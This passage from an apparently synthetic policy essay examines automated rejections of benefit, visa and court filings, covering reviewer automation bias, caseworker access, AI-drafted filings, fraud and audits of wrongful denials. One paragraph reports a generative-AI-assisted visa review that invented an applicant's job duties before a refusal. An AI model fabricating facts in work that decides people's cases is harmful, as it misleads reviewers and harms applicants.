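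These programs assess eligibility rather than page numbers or signatures, but the same design would suit an intake screen. Its mistakes would then mostly be wrong approvals (loss A), and only a person could impose the much larger loss L. However, if INSS banned automatic refusals, its staff would have to review about 47,000 more cases a month. It could reduce that workload by letting the software ask for missing documents, which it can already do, and sending only contradictory applications to staff. Simple fixes would also help, such as the auditors' recommendation that the software check whether a child is old enough to be legally independent.

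### When reviewers approve whatever the software says

A rule that a person must make every refusal does little good if that person doesn't properly examine the case. Officers in West Bengal signed thousands of software-generated notices a day. In Canada, internal figures suggest that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application, according to Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Moayyed argues that officers who see a high-risk flag tend to look for reasons to refuse. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to defer to a machine.

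Moayyed's experience gives this only limited support. Among thousands of refusals, Moayyed had seen risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times. That could mean that the indicators rarely matter, or that officers rarely write them down. Applicants can't find out, because the records they can obtain do not plainly show whether automated sorting played a part. They also have no formal way to challenge it. Researchers at the University of Toronto compared the department's own assessment of the system with thousands of Reddit posts and found that applicants were left to guess from other people's results. People who post about visas online are probably more frustrated than most applicants, but the lack of information affects everyone who applies.

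Other agencies could copy one of IRCC's safeguards against officers deferring to software. Another IRCC tool looks for patterns in confirmed fraud and flags applications for further checks, but the department does not pass the results directly to the officer who decides the case. This would be harder for formal defects, since a clerk has to know which page the software has marked as missing. The software could instead show the clerk the question "Is there a signature on page 4?" without its own answer.

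Human review can also fail when software prepares what the reviewer reads. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) bans generative AI from supporting decisions on applications. But according to New Canadian Media, the Toronto Star reported that a review assisted by generative AI contained invented details of an applicant's job duties, and the application was then refused.

An agency can test its reviewers by occasionally adding valid filings flagged as defective to their queue and counting how many of these errors they catch. If they catch few, the agency should treat the software's flags as the final decisions and measure its errors on that basis. More time per file would probably help, but only if the reviewer also has the original documents and the authority to disagree with the software.

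### Offering a person to talk to

The flexible interviews in Los Angeles show how much access to a caseworker can matter. The county had been scheduling interviews without asking applicants when they were free. In the experiment, some applicants could instead call a special line from 7:30 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. on weekdays and for most of Saturday. If they did not call, a caseworker still phoned at the scheduled time. Five days after applying, 27% of this group had been approved, compared with 14% of the others, according to NBER. Agencies with long phone queues, such as Nebraska's Medicaid agency, might find this harder to copy.

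Courts can reduce filers' need for help by building guidance into the form. The Stanford Filing Fairness Project's *Filing Fairness Toolkit* (2023) recommends programs that ask plain-language questions and use the answers to produce a complete court document, along with support in person and online. The project says that each of its recommendations is already in use in courts somewhere in the United States at little cost. It expects fewer rejections, but its main evidence of savings is a Florida study of e-filing in general, which found that filing over two million documents a year electronically saved nearly $1 million.

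### Machine-written filings and fraud

Strict formal checks are a weak defense against a flood of AI-drafted filings because chatbots also help people with bad claims fix formal defects, which raises s. In the second case in the table, raising s from 0.6 to 0.98 is enough to favor admitting over rejecting.

The number of filings is still a problem, because more filings mean less staff time for each. A court with too many weak complaints needs a quick way to examine their substance, such as having a judge check early whether a complaint describes a legal wrong. It could also limit how often one person may file. These measures could also shut out good claims, but at least they respond to what is wrong with the filings.

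Fraud is a stronger argument for strictness when a wrong approval is expensive or irreversible. Even then, a formal requirement is justified only if it stops dishonest people more often than honest ones. Someone who plans to steal benefits has good reason to complete the form carefully and to try again after a rejection. Checking their identity or confirming their wages with an employer is more likely to catch them than closing their file because they missed a call.

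Official error figures can make fraud look more common than it is. About 10.6% of US food stamp spending in fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion, was improper, according to FOX 4's *USDA* (2026). But that total includes underpayments as well as overpayments. The US Department of Agriculture's Food and Nutrition Service acknowledged in *USDA Releases Annual SNAP Payment Error Rates for FY 2024* (2025) that the rate does not measure fraud.

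### Auditing rejections

Making any of these choices well requires knowing how many rejected people had good claims. In US unemployment insurance, the Department of Labor investigates this by checking random samples of denials. According to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, the program samples at least 150 denials of each of three types in every state each year. Investigators read the file and conduct new interviews. Over ten years, they found that between 9% and 19% of denials were improper. The program is continuing, since the Department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gives states instructions for completing the 2025 samples.

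The results can show where a process goes wrong. In 2023, about 35% of Georgia's denials for insufficient past wages were improper, compared with 11% nationally. The Georgia sample had only 146 cases, so the true rate could easily be eight points higher or lower, but it was clearly above the national rate. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in these denials. Georgia therefore needs better wage records, or an easier way for workers to correct them, more than it needs better-trained reviewers.

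A single error rate can also mislead. California made an error in 97% of its wage-related denials, but only about 26% of those denials were improper. Most of the errors were failures to follow the required procedure for considering a worker's more recent wages, and following it usually would not have changed the result.

Food stamp agencies conduct similar audits. States review a random sample of denied and closed cases every month, and federal staff recheck some of them, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. Its *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 44.5% of these cases had at least one error in fiscal year 2023. The decision was wrong in 17% of cases, the notice was inaccurate in 18%, and the notice was unclear in 15%. Some cases had more than one error.

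Neither audit fully measures false rejections. The unemployment investigators examine only the type of issue on which the state based its denial. A food stamp denial over a missed interview can presumably count as accurate if the agency followed the rules, even if the household was eligible. Auditors of formal rejections should therefore also check whether the person would have qualified without the defect. They could phone a few hundred rejected applicants and collect the missing proof themselves, and they should report how many people they could not reach.

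Publishing error rates has not been enough to lower them. The food stamp error rate for denials and closures rose from 23% in 2016 to about 45% in 2023. In 2024 it was 82% in Georgia and 18% in Idaho, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. The gap suggests that many states could do much better under the same federal program.

States have little financial reason to keep eligible people enrolled. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, points out that the federal government penalizes states for payment errors, while Congress abolished performance bonuses in 2018. States with high payment error rates will also have to pay part of the cost of benefits. A state can lower its payment errors by demanding more proof from everyone, and it pays no comparable penalty when eligible people drop out. FRAC blames these incentives for recent falls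 in enrollment, including a 50% drop in Arizona in about a year, though enrollment figures alone cannot establish the cause. Congress could make the incentives more balanced by also penalizing states for wrongful denials.
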